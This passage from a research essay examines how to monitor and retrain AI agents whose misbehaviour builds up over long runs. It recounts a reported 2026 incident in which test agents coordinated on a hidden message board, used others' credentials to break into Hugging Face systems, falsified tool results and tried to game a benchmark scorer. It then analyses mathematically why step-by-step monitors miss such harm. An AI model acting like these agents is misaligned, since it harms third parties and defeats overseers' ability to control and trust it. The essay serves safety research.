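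Sofroniew and colleagues found that these vectors track the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming text, not a lasting state, though the model can still draw on earlier parts of a run by attending to them. A monitor meant to assess a whole run would therefore have to collect its own readings over time.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a specified software vulnerability. Between July 11 and 13, agents from these tests broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

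METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the scale of the incident. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

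Nobody had asked for this, and the instructions told each agent to use only the specified vulnerability. But some of the tasks were impossible, and the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI found 198 tasks out of 898 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to take part the longer OpenAI let them work.

The two reports differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they mainly wanted to understand how the benchmark's automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the required answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them, a check OpenAI had not implemented. METR's account fits the messages better, because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate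 solution. Still, METR had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents that made mistakes, so the motive is uncertain.

The agents divided the work. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to this coordinator. To get results that would help the others, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores. An agent might contribute by maintaining a shared tool that another agent then used in the attack, so the first agent's run would show only part of the harm.

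Some early steps looked minor. In May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking others to upload it. On June 27, a security tool detected suspicious activity in OpenAI's research environment. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call team advised that stopping the test was not necessary.

Many later steps were plainly wrong on their own, such as using other people's credentials, and the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. The harm was therefore visible in some individual steps. OpenAI says that its auto-review system, in which another model checks risky actions before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. It also says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach.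 OpenAI made both claims with the benefit of hindsight.

OpenAI's plan for preventing another incident includes stronger isolation, wider monitoring of reasoning and actions, and reward models that penalise misaligned behaviour in training. It does not include steering, rerouting or probes on activations. METR could not test interventions on the main model's activations because it could not run the model, and remedies were outside the scope of its investigation. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that its production software and system prompt could reduce the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. Any method that works on activations should have to beat that baseline.

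### The arithmetic of many steps

A monitor that judges one step at a time has to be extraordinarily accurate to be useful over a long run. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 steps is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.63$$

With 1,200 harmless runs of that length, a developer should expect about 1,200 false alarms. Limiting false alarms to 1% of runs would require an error rate of about 0.001% per step.

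A stricter monitor doesn't help if the harm barely shows in any one step. Suppose the monitor scores each step, scores on harmless runs have a standard deviation of 1, and misbehaviour raises the average score by 0.1. A threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless steps would then flag only about 0.14% of steps in a misbehaving run.

Adding up the scores works much better. Over $n$ independent steps, the total shift is $0.1n$, while the standard deviation of the sum grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. The shift in standard deviations is therefore

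$$\frac{0.1\,n}{\sqrt{n}}=0.1\sqrt{n}$$

For 900 steps this is 3. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs would now catch about 75% of misbehaving ones.

Real steps are not independent. All the steps in a run share the same task and often the same tools, and the text from each step becomes part of the input to the next. An unusually difficult but honest task might raise every score in the run. If any two steps have a correlation of $\rho$, the shift becomes

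$$\frac{0.1\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

This can never exceed $0.1/\sqrt{\rho}$, however long the run. A correlation of only 0.01 limits it to 1 standard deviation. Correlation that fades quickly reduces it less. The last column below assumes a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring steps, which halves with each further step.

| Steps | Independent | Constant correlation of 0.01 | Correlation that fades |
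|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 900 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 5.8 |

A longer run can make up for the loss if the correlation between steps fades, but not if it stays constant, because then more steps only give a more precise measurement of what they all have in common.

A developer could subtract each run's starting level from its later scores. That might work for agents like those Li and colleagues studied, where the first step carried almost no sign of later deception. It would fail if the disposition to misbehave is in the weights and raises scores from the beginning, because the subtraction would also remove the signal. Summing scores over the whole run dilutes misbehaviour that starts late. If only the last 300 of 900 independent steps are affected, the sum over the whole run shifts by 1 standard deviation, but the sum over those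 300 shifts by 1.7. However, a monitor that searches many stretches for the highest-scoring one will find more peaks that arise by chance.

Correlation between false alarms lowers the 63% figure. Suppose the 1,000 steps fall into 100 blocks of ten, and the monitor flags either a whole block or none of it. The chance of at least one false alarm in a run drops to 9.5%. The average number of wrongly flagged steps is still one per run, but they are concentrated in fewer runs.

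Missed detections also cluster. If a monitor has an independent 10% chance of catching each of 20 bad steps, it will catch at least one 88% of the time. If it scores all 20 the same way, the chance may be as low as 10%. During the Hugging Face attack, agents copied techniques from the board, and over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active there for some time joined in quickly. Their runs were far from independent, so a monitor that missed a technique in one run could have missed it in hundreds.

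### What a training loss on whole runs would need

Detecting a bad run is not enough to change the model that produced it. Representation rerouting compares activations one token at a time, and its test on harmful function calls used requests that were harmful from the start. Extending it to harm that builds up would require some way to turn a verdict on a run into changes at particular steps. One possible loss is

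$$\mathcal{L}=c_s\sum_{t\in R^-}w_t\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_t,h'_t)\big)+\frac{c_r}{|R^+|}\sum_{t\in R^+}\|h_t-h'_t\|_2$$

where $R^-$ is a harmful run, $R^+$ an acceptable one, $h_t$ and $h'_t$ the activations at step $t$ before and after training, and $w_t$ the share of the blame that step $t$ receives. None of the control methods described so far trains on a loss like this. The formula is easy to write down, but somebody has to supply $R^-$, $w_t$ and $R^+$.

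Finding $R^-$ means labelling whole runs, which is slow and expensive. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to study some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, or roughly $300 per transcript. This covered a full investigation, not only labels, but METR also had the advantage of starting from a known incident. METR's AI analysis agents were sometimes biased towards the agent they were reading about and played down malicious behaviour. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had falsified while testing ways to fool the scorer, so a labeller who trusted the transcript could be wrong about what had happened.

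In the Hugging Face attack, a label could also apply either to one agent's run or to the combined work of hundreds of agents. Labelling only the run that completed the break-in would leave out the agents that planned it, but if every run that used the message board were labelled, some agents that had only asked a question would be included.

Assigning blame within a run is harder still. Spreading it equally across the steps is simplest, but if five steps out of 1,000 were decisive, they would receive 0.5% of the weight. The rest would go towards disrupting ordinary work such as reading files and running tests. Acceptable runs contain the same kinds of steps, so the two halves of the loss would conflict.

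A better way to assign blame is with the restarts that Merrill and Srivastava used to find when a model commits to deception. The blame for step $k$ would be $\hat p(k)-\hat p(k-1)$, where $\hat p(k)$ is now the share of continuations from step $k$ that end in harm. These differences add up to the change in risk over the whole run, so nothing is counted twice.

Running 50 continuations from each of 1,000 steps takes about as much computation as 25,000 full runs, because the continuations are on average half as long as the original. Even then, the method only works if some steps change the risk a lot. If each step raises the risk by 0.1 percentage points, distinguishing that from zero would take about 4.5 million continuations per step when the risk is near 50%. Comparing points 100 steps apart would take only about 450 continuations from each, since the risk would differ by 10 percentage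 points. The method can therefore realistically attribute gradual harm to long stretches of a run, but not to individual steps.

Activations might help to narrow the search. If the desperate vector reliably spikes when a model considers cheating, a developer could restart runs around those points first. The test would still be needed, because some spikes will come before an honest admission of failure. Restarting also requires restoring the environment to its earlier state, which is feasible for one agent in a container but much less so when hundreds of other agents are changing the same systems.

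Training the model to lower the summed score for the whole run avoids deciding which steps are to blame, but it can remove the signal without changing what the agent does. If each of 900 steps contributes a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, a very small change to each step's activations is enough to erase the whole signal. Evidence is easier to hide when it is fainter in each step, and training against deception detectors has already produced undetected deception in some settings, even where the detector had a much clearer signal.

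The acceptable runs in $R^+$ have to protect planning and persistence, which make an agent useful but also give it more opportunities to cause harm. Examples of short, successful tasks would not be enough. The most informative pairs would come from two agents given the same impossible task, where one cheats and the other works hard, fails and reports that it failed. The set should also include legitimate shortcuts, cooperation through developer-approved channels, and difficult tasks that an agent solved after many failures. Without these, training could teach the model to break down whenever it has been struggling for a while.

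A breakdown also does more damage in an agent than in a chatbot. When rerouting turns a chatbot's harmful answer into gibberish, the user gets a useless reply, but an agent that starts producing gibberish halfway through moving a database might leave it corrupted. The training would need to produce a safe behavior instead, such as stopping and reporting the problem.

To tell whether such training had worked, a developer would have to check both the rate of cheating on ExploitGym and how many of the other 700 tasks the agent could still solve, especially those that had previously taken the longest. A fall in cheating would not be enough, because an agent that gave up after its first failed attempt would hardly ever cheat.
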